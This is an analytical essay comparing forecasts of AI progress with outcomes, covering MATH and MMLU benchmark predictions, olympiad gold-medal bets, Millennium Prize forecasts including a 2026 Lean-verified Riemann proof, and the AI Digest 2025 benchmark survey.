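Metaculus and Steinhardt missed by about 4 points on each test, in opposite directions. Hypermind did about as well on MATH but was 14 points too low on MMLU, even though a month before its forecasts closed, Steinhardt had publicly said its median was too low. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) thought Hypermind's traders were less informed, and suspected that a display of current scores had anchored some of them.

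In that essay, Steinhardt ranks Metaculus and himself first, then the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. He competed and also judged the unclear cases, and he acknowledges that two tests make a small sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the ranking in arguing that such records should help decide how much weight to give each group's longer-range forecasts. One year of scores on two related exams is weak evidence for that purpose, though using a longer record this way seems sensible.

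In July 2022, Metaculus users' median forecasts for June 2024 were 83% on MATH and 88% on MMLU, and by August 2023 they had raised these to 88.9% and 90.2%. For June 2025, their initial forecasts were 88% and 93%. The MATH record had reached 94.8% by January 2025, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), so their 2022 forecast was about 7 points too low. Hypermind's 2021 forecast for June 2025 was about 43 points too low. Minerva probably explains most of the difference, because Metaculus users had seen it and the Hypermind forecasters had not.

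The final medians on Metaculus look better still, but they are poor evidence of foresight because forecasters could update until the question closed. On MATH, the last median was 95%. On *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), a question about MMLU by the user isinlor, the community's date was 18 August 2025 and the question resolved on 20 June. The final median was clearly too high on Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), where 36 forecasters expected 80.6 on the hardest QuALITY questions by January 2025 and the result was 69.7. Developers may have lost interest in submitting models to an ageing test, in which case the low score would not show that AI had stalled.

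### The XPT's probabilities

XPT participants finished in October 2022, so they too could have known about Minerva. They underestimated the 2024 scores on all three tests. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome, which presumably means a score at least that high.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
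| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

Fair odds in the experts' favour are perhaps two or three to one. Multiplying the ratios as if the scores were independent would give about 17 to one, but the same language models raised all three scores. The experts' figures may also come from only a few people. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) counts only five to nine AI specialists on the XPT's questions about advanced AI.

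Steinhardt reports that the AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. Their median was about 15 points below Metaculus' figure of 94.8%. Those percentiles imply that the experts gave a score that high a probability of about 5%, but the institute reports 21.4%. The institute may have averaged individual probabilities, or used an earlier date or stricter rules under which the winning score was lower. The experts' error was therefore somewhere between moderate and large.

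In the superforecasters' first answers on MATH, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, only about 5 points above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, and thinks the experts may have done better partly because they heard about Minerva's result in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

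GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on MMLU, already existed when the XPT closed, but OpenAI had not yet announced it. The participant who criticised Hypermind's traders had withdrawn from the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result long before the public did. Part of the XPT's error on MMLU therefore came from forecasters not knowing what an existing model could do. That doesn't excuse the superforecasters' narrow range. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was about 90%, but Metaculus users later gave an even chance of a higher score.

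### Why the forecasts were too low

Forecasters' failure to extrapolate from past progress explains the later misses on MMLU well. Between July 2020 and March 2022, the best score by a model without special training for the test rose from 43.9% to 67.5%, or about 1.2 points a month. Another 15 months at that pace would have brought it to 85.5%, within a point of the outcome. Hypermind's forecast of 72.5% implied that progress would slow to less than a third of its earlier rate. Forecasters had no obvious reason to expect such a slowdown, particularly since Minerva did much better on science and mathematics questions than the record holder, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. Steinhardt calculated that a model combining the two systems' strengths would already have scored 74.2%.

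The same rule would not have worked for MATH. In 2021 there was hardly any trend to extend, because models had scored 7% at best. A year later there were two scores, 6.9% and 50.3%, and the line through them rises by 2.9 points a month. Extending it gives 85.1% for June 2023, which is 15 points too high, and more than 100% by the end of that year. Steinhardt saw that on other benchmarks slower gains usually followed a sudden leap, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier speed. His resulting forecast of 71% was very close to the outcome.

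New methods account for the unexpected leap in scores in 2022. Google made Minerva by further training an existing language model on mathematical and technical text. It also prompted the model to write out its reasoning step by step, and took the most common final answer from many attempts. Choosing the most common answer added almost 17 points, compared with 7 from making the model 8.7 times larger.

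OpenAI's researchers set the 2023 MATH record by training GPT-4 to lay out its solutions in steps. Steinhardt roughly estimates that 11 points of the gain came from a larger, better-trained model with more data, and 8 from training on worked solutions with correct answers. He subtracts one point because the model had less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. GPT-4 set the MMLU record without step-by-step reasoning, and he attributes most of that gain to scale.

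Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, came later. The 94.8% that settled the Metaculus question is also the score that OpenAI reported in 2024 for o1, a model it had trained this way to reason at length. Nobody could have predicted this method from the 2022 scores, but Metaculus users came within about 7 points of the result because they expected rapid progress to continue. For his own forecast, Steinhardt similarly listed several possible improvements, estimated what each might add, and assumed that only some would happen. Most of them did, and he had also overlooked the effect of more training data. A change of method therefore explains the 2021 error on MATH much better than the later errors, because by then forecasters had good reason to expect more such changes.

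### What a compute count would have predicted

No compute-counting forecast published in 2022 seems to have predicted a score for either exam by a given date. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* covers the compute inputs that XPT participants forecast, but converting those inputs into a test score requires a further rule. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, after most of the rise in scores.

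In 2021, the MATH creators found that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size", as quoted on Planned Obsolescence, a blog on which Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper reviewed the forecasts in 2023. The creators concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. They were right, but the better algorithms arrived within about eighteen months.

A rough count is possible with numbers that Steinhardt had in July 2022. Minerva gained 7 points on MATH from a model 8.7 times larger, which is 7.4 points per OOM. On MMLU, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 53.9%, against 43.2% for one with 6.7 billion. That is 7.6 points per OOM. If the smaller and larger models read similar amounts of text, these are also gains per OOM of training compute. Suppose effective compute grew by 1 OOM in the following year, the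 rate that Aschenbrenner later used. The forecasts for June 2023 would then have been:

MATH: 50.3 + 7.4 ≈ 58%

MMLU: 67.5 + 7.6 ≈ 75%

Both estimates are 11 or 12 points too low, so this method would have done worse than Hypermind on MATH and only slightly better on MMLU. The method leaves out gains from using a trained model better, such as those from Minerva's voting. Aschenbrenner calls such gains "unhobbling".

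A forecaster who counts compute could include those gains by fitting scores to effective compute across successive generations of models. But if effective compute grows by a constant 1 OOM a year, plotting scores against it is the same as plotting them against time. The MMLU forecast is again about 85%, and the MATH forecast is again far too high. Counting compute would have improved on extending a straight line through past scores only if the forecaster had expected the growth of effective compute to speed up or slow down.

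### Contamination and the rules of the contest

Models learn from internet text, which includes copies of both exams, so they may have memorised some answers. If so, part of the rise in scores reflects recall. The contest's rules partly guard against this. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* excludes models trained specifically on MMLU data, and the MATH rules forbid training on the test questions. In 2023, one technique added about 10 points, but Steinhardt disqualified it because its developers had trained on data the rules did not allow. Such rules cannot reliably exclude exam questions that are mixed into billions of pages of ordinary text.

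Even substantial contamination would not excuse the forecasters' errors, because they were predicting the published score, and leaked answers were one of the things that could raise it. Contamination matters more when judging ability from the scores. MMLU's questions came from sources such as practice exams, so GPT-3 could already have seen some of them when it scored 44%. But larger models memorise more, so GPT-3's possible exposure doesn't show how much of the later gain was real.

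Questions about future events cannot leak in this way. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found that leading models such as GPT-4 Turbo forecast only about as well as the median of people with little or no forecasting experience. This is weaker than their exam results, although forecasting is a different skill. Models later provided better evidence that the mathematical progress was real by solving problems that had no published solution to memorise. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes "dozens of esoteric theorems falling to AI".

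Letting a model run code made a larger measurable difference to the MATH record than any known leak. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code, compared with the official record of 69.6%. Readers of Steinhardt's essay disagreed about whether this should count. One argued that the contests behind MATH ban calculators, and that code can solve some problems by trying a thousand possibilities. Another replied that the program runs on the same hardware as the model. If such a result had counted by the deadline, the Metaculus median of 74% would have been 10 points too low instead of 4 points too high.

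## Mathematics from olympiad gold to open problems

Each problem on the MATH test has a short final answer that a program can compare with the correct one. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians, requires full proofs instead. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The gold-medal threshold varies with how hard the problems are.

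### Gold in July 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for gold. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), Google entered officially and the IMO certified its result, while OpenAI tried the problems without entering. GDN Online reports that three former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's solutions. Both models worked in ordinary language, unlike the companies' earlier systems.

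The best-documented forecast of this event came from an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who pioneered training from human feedback. They disagreed about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, and in November 2021 they were looking for a nearer event that they would predict differently. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Both forecasts appear in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

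Christiano thought that an AI would need luck to win gold. He said a conventional theorem-proving program might solve the geometry, some of the inequalities and equations, and the easiest problems, which would be enough for gold if those topics dominated that year and the threshold was low. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. A commenter who had served on the jury of a harder contest agreed that an AI would need luck. He estimated that in 2015 a specialised program could have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the hardest problem.

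The 2025 problems did happen to suit AI. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any that AI had solved. But Christiano was wrong about the kind of system that would succeed, since the ones that won gold were general language models.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those olympiads. None did, but only because of how he defined the hardest problem. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Problem 3 was on combinatorics that year and problem 6 on algebra, and in such cases his rule treated problem 3 as the hardest, which the systems failed to solve. In 2025, neither company's model solved problem 6.

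### Scoring the gold-medal forecasts

The table gives the logarithmic score of each forecast, where zero is perfect.

| Forecaster | When | Chance of gold | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% | −3.77 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | −2.53 |
| XPT domain experts | October 2022 | 8.6% | −2.45 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | −1.83 |
| Traders | Just before the news, July 2025 | About 26% | −1.35 |
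| Manifold | Early 2022 | 40% | −0.92 |
| Manifold | July 2024, after the silver | 69% | −0.37 |

Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and the superforecasters equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about seven to one. The superforecasters also had little to gain from giving such a low probability, since they would have scored −0.02 to Yudkowsky's −0.17 if no AI had won gold. They finished four months after Google's Minerva raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50%, so they had seen evidence that Yudkowsky had not. The deadline was also closer by then, but this hardly justifies a probability one-seventh of his.

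The XPT's worst AI forecast was on the olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad, and domain experts gave 24.6%. All four outcomes reflect progress in the same language models, so the olympiad result is only partly new evidence against the superforecasters.

Christiano had proposed that Yudkowsky should get "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won a gold medal, meaning that others should double their trust in him relative to Christiano. If no AI did, Christiano would have gained only an eighth of a bit. A commenter thought a factor of two was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question, and suggested 1.05. Christiano largely accepted the criticism. The factor of two is right for their olympiad forecasts, but those forecasts followed only loosely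 from their wider views of AI.

Christiano had also written that if an AI won gold and he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He expected to learn little about extrapolating trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate.

In a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, written before the 2025 contest, Christiano gave two explanations for his low number. The first was that people tend to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for a machine, and he had competed at the IMO himself. The second was that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had at first thought gold in 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds.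 He also promised to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. After the result he conceded, and the market resolved yes.

Manifold's early price is weak evidence of foresight, though it looks impressive in the table. The market was new, it used play money, and a single user had just pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. He still thought 40% was too high but said that betting more would lock up his money for years.

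The price later reached 69% after Google DeepMind's silver in July 2024, and in 2025 it fell from 82% to 45%. A week before the announcements, traders gave gold about a 50% chance, and this dropped to about 26% because no company had said it was trying. Traders were partly guessing whether a laboratory would try, and they could not see how good the unreleased models were. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model available to the public, scored only about 31% on the same olympiad problems. The news from OpenAI raised the Manifold price to 93%.

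Metaculus users answered questions with stricter conditions. For *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), 296 forecasters had a median of 15 August 2026. In an earlier version of that forecast, the middle half of the probability ran from March 2025 to October 2028. For *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), 21 forecasters had a median of December 2025 and a lower quartile of June 2025. They therefore gave a public model a 25% to 50% chance of winning gold by July 2025, and would presumably have given a higher chance to any model winning. The models that won in July 2025 were neither open-source nor public, so their result settled neither question. *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) concerns a prize for a model that its makers share publicly, and forecasters at one point gave only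 17% to 2025.

### Perfect scores and Cotra's forecasts for 2026

AI solved all six problems a year later. After the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu were the first to announce perfect scores. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, Xiaohongshu said no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging.

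Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, had expected an AI to solve the hardest problem. In January 2026 she chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She checked all ten on Planned Obsolescence on 13 August, with help from two AI models.

| Area | About 80% by the end of 2026 | In August | About 20% by the end of 2026 | In August |
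|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 IMO problem | Done | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, as good as admired ones | Not done |
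| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |

Cotra concluded that AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, slightly ahead in games, and roughly on schedule in video and logistics. She estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

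The count of successes supports a smaller correction. Cotra's probabilities imply five successes by the end of December, four from the easier list and one from the harder. By mid-August about 60% of the forecast period had passed, so a steady pace would have produced three. AI had three successes, including the visual novel, or four counting the mathematics paper. If Cotra expected more successes late in the year, AI was further ahead than this calculation suggests. But ten forecasts are too few to measure a difference of 30%, and she notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

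The paper is ambiguous because finding a proof is different from writing a publishable paper. By August, AI agents had found computer-verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Several people told Cotra that the agents still could not explain their work well enough to write the paper alone. She had mainly been thinking of the mathematics, so she judged that AI had beaten her forecast "in spirit". Later evidence strengthens that judgement. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the decades-old problem with a counterexample.

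### Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In LEAP's second survey, *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the other six. They answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, just after the olympiad golds.

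The table compares the median expert's probabilities with a simple base rate. One solution in 25 years suggests an average of 0.04 solutions a year. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.04*t*).

| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Base rate, any solver | Log score if yes | Log score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9% | −2.30 | −0.11 |
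| 2030 | 20% | 19% | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% | −0.51 | −0.92 |

The median expert's probabilities up to 2030 nearly match the base rate for a solution by anyone. An expert with these probabilities would have to think that AI would barely speed up work on these problems before 2031, or that it would speed up the work but often make no essential contribution. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

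The experts disagreed widely, which the median does not show. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave no more than 10%. For 2040, the top tenth gave at least 95% and the bottom tenth gave no more than 10%.

Experts with high forecasts often cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Forecasters took him to mean the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They also pointed to the olympiad medals and to rising scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, and noted that other people or programs can verify a proof. Most of them thought improved language models, combined with proof-checking software and human mathematicians, would be enough.

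One mathematician objected that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several experts thought that the Millennium problems needed new concepts and that language models could not invent them. The Clay Institute's president had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems. Another respondent argued that training a model to surpass experts might be a different task from training it to match them, because someone has to supply problems on which training can reward success.

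According to Murphy and colleagues, a yes needs only a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution, and nobody has to receive the prize money. If people and AI worked together, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without it. Many sceptical experts wrongly relied on the rules for awarding the prize, and concluded that a yes by 2027 or even 2030 was almost impossible, however good AI became. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and for the Poincaré conjecture the gap was more than seven years.

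### The Riemann hypothesis and the formal answer

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The hypothesis, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

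AI had already settled several other major problems that autumn. In October, OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). They also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

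The Riemann proof arrived fourteen months after the LEAP survey. The median expert had given well under a 10% chance of such a result in that period. Hassabis's forecast was closer, since his window ended around July 2026 and AI helped to solve a Millennium problem four months later, though at another company and on a different problem.

The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have resolved the LEAP question. The 2027 question can now resolve yes only if the Clay Institute reports a solution by the end of that year. The five mathematicians would then probably have to judge Claude's share of the work, because Alpöge guided the approach. A favourable verdict is likely, since Alpöge says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If the Clay Institute reports nothing until it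 awards the prize, however, the 2027 question will resolve no, and an expert who gave 10% will get an excellent score because of the institute's procedures, even though the proof already exists.

ESPAI respondents made a much larger error in 2023. Grace and colleagues asked when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, by around 2050. The Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify under Alpöge's guidance. The invariant subspace result fits better, because an internal Anthropic model found the argument and researchers then confirmed it. If that result counts, respondents were about 24 years too late and overestimated the wait by a factor of nearly nine. The forecast depends heavily on the question's wording, but even half the predicted wait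 would have put the milestone in 2037.

ESPAI respondents also forecast that it would take 22 years, until about 2045, for AI to routinely and autonomously prove theorems that top journals would publish, including choosing which theorems to prove. The size of the error in this forecast is still unknown, because the famous results of 2026 settled questions that mathematicians had posed and do not show that AI can choose its own questions well.

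Before 2025 began, the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem that year. *2025 in AI predictions* grades the forecast as false. His logarithmic score is −0.92, better than the median LEAP expert would get if that survey's question resolved yes in 2027. His deadline was less than eleven months too early. Metaculus also has a question on a Millennium problem, but it requires the AI to work independently and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed publication, so the Riemann proof may never resolve it.

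### Why mathematics moved so fast

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In Lean, a person or a model states the theorem formally. The model then writes a proof, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the previous ones. The program accepts or rejects the proof regardless of how it was found.

This helps in reinforcement learning, because the developer can have a model attempt a theorem thousands of times and grade the attempts with the checker, without paying a mathematician to read them. It also weakens the LEAP respondent's objection about surpassing experts, because the checker can reward a proof of a statement that no expert has proved. But the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, so developers need many problems near the limit of its ability.

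The models behind the 2025 olympiad golds wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and people graded them, so formal proof cannot be the main explanation for the results. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and the use of more computing power while the model worked on a problem. Many mathematical problems have a numerical answer that a program can check, and training on those probably helped with proofs too.

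Formal proof also solved the problem of persuading mathematicians that the 2026 results were correct. The Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines, too many for any referee to read, yet mathematicians accepted it within a day. Several days later Alpöge and Claude had a 76,000-line version. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes his computer checks, which confirmed both versions. Forecasters who extrapolated from the Poincaré conjecture had allowed years for verification, but computers removed most of that delay.

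Cotra's list also includes work that no program can check, such as organising a wedding. An AI would have to negotiate with caterers and satisfy a couple's taste, and a mistake might come to light only on the day. In August 2026 she thought AI was still far from managing this, though it had already exceeded her expectations in mathematics. In 2025, LEAP's more optimistic experts had already given the advantage of checkable work as a reason for their forecasts. Forecasters could have used this advantage to predict that AI would progress faster in mathematics than in most other work, even if they could not predict the year.

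No compute counter seems to have published a date for when AI would win olympiad gold or solve a famous open problem. Aschenbrenner's closest forecast, from June 2024, was that AI would beat PhDs at raw problem-solving in 2025 or 2026, "or so". The mathematical results fit it well, and he had also predicted large gains from letting models think longer. But the forecast is too broad to show how early or late he was on either milestone. Counting compute alone would not have given a date, because nobody knew how many orders of magnitude more compute it would take to get from a model that could pass exams to one that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even Cotra used judgement for her 2026 forecasts, and those for mathematics were still too cautious.

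## One-year forecasts for 2025: benchmarks and risk levels

In December 2024, a year before making her ten forecasts for 2026, Cotra answered a survey about how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran it with members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Respondents forecast the best scores on five benchmarks and the risk levels that OpenAI would report for its models, as well as AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology. They forecast about a year ahead, whereas XPT participants had forecast exam scores more than two years ahead.

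### The AI Digest survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers advertised it on Twitter, to AI Digest's mailing list and through their own contacts, so it mostly reached people who already followed the debate about AI risk. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, found that 73% of respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The survey's HLMI is an easier milestone than ESPAI's because it leaves out physical work. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

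The five benchmarks test different skills:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. The median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from software projects written in the language Python. The AI edits the project's code, and automatic tests check the result.
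- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, in which competitors look for a weakness in a program. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and 25 hours per task.
- OSWorld has 369 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Computer science students completed 72.4% of them.
- FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

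| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts missed by an average of 10 points, compared with 40 for a forecast of no change.

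More than a third of respondents also gave an optional range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, so the group's stated confidence was about right. Hypermind's forecasters had done much worse in 2021, when both exam scores fell outside their 90% intervals.

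### Reasons for the errors

The forecasts for Cybench had the largest error. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard but did not extend the trend in scores. Many also expected companies not to publish high scores, because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

An outdated starting point probably contributed to the error as well. Binksmith and colleagues had told respondents that the record was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

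Respondents who gave low forecasts for OSWorld tended to think it required visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI thinks they overstated the need for these skills, because an AI can do much of the test without a graphical interface, though few people seem to have known that at the time. The size of the forecast error is uncertain because scores from the start and end of the year are not strictly comparable. OSWorld's maintainers keep changing the test, including most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages.

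SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which respondents overestimated scores. They argued that coding suited models trained to reason, that companies worked especially hard on this benchmark, and that scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI considers all three arguments broadly right and is slightly puzzled that scores stopped so far short of 90%. However, it also reports that all the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecast of 88% required a single model to solve more than all of them combined.

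Some of the SWE-bench error also came from the wrong starting point. Several respondents started from about 72%, the score OpenAI had reported for its new model o3. But Binksmith and colleagues say that o3 had five attempts at each problem, while the survey counted only single attempts, for which the record was 62%. The forecast of 88% was 16 points above 72%, and the same gain from 62% would have given 78%, 3 points below the outcome.

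The RE-Bench forecast may be less accurate than it looks. The outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. A small group of Metaculus users forecast the same benchmarks. Their median for RE-Bench was 1.25 in early 2025, according to Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. It later fell to 0.933 on Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024), which was further from the outcome.

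### The effect of o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. The model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among responses so far.

The FrontierMath forecast in the table was therefore accurate largely by accident. The median was about 30 points too low among respondents who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards, which gave a combined median of 40%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 people forecast before o3 and 275 after it. If the survey had opened a few weeks later, its FrontierMath forecast would probably have been around 50%.

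Part of the later group's error came from a difference in measurement. The 24% figure was OpenAI's own, but Epoch AI's tests determined the outcome, and o3 scored at most 18.7% on those. Metaculus users overreacted more. In *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median of 15 forecasters was at one point 65.7% and the lower quartile was 52%, both well above the eventual 40.7%. They had more time to correct themselves than the survey's respondents, and the last Metaculus estimate was 42.4%.

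The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey also expected too high a score. In May 2025 he thought it would clearly exceed 50%, and considered even 75% a reasonable forecast, since only about a quarter of the problems were at research level. He now thinks he gave too much weight to o3's sudden gain. He also thinks the problems' difficulty labels are a poor guide to which ones AI can solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

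### Short and long timelines

Ajeya Cotra came third of the 413 people on the leaderboard. In her review of her forecasts, she says she made them on 13 December, a week before o3 was announced, and expected too much progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Three members of the AI Futures Project who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st. They did especially well on Cybench, and each did worst on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where he had expected too much progress. The survey had eleven questions, many of them about closely related skills, so luck must account for part of this ranking.

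Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The accuracy of their benchmark forecasts averaged −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the later group, on a scale where higher was better and individual results ranged from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI gives a p-value of 0.39, so a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time if the groups were equally accurate.

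Epoch AI suggests that people with such different views of the future got such similar results because they can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree about what the scores show. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks human-level AI is fairly near, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Epoch AI traces much of their disagreement to how closely they think benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI.

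This weakens an inference that the AI Futures Project draws but calls naive. The inference is that the world seems to be on course for HLMI in 2030, because the median respondent expected it then and was about right on benchmarks. Respondents with later dates were at least as accurate, so the same reasoning would support their dates equally well.

### AI 2027 on SWE-bench Verified

Aschenbrenner does not appear to have forecast a score on any of these five benchmarks. AI 2027, which relies partly on compute, forecast scores on two of them in April 2025. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the best score by then was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The forecast, made only a few months ahead, was 10.5 points too high. The scenario's starting score was 72%, so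 it predicted a gain of 13 points, while the actual gain was 2.5 points.

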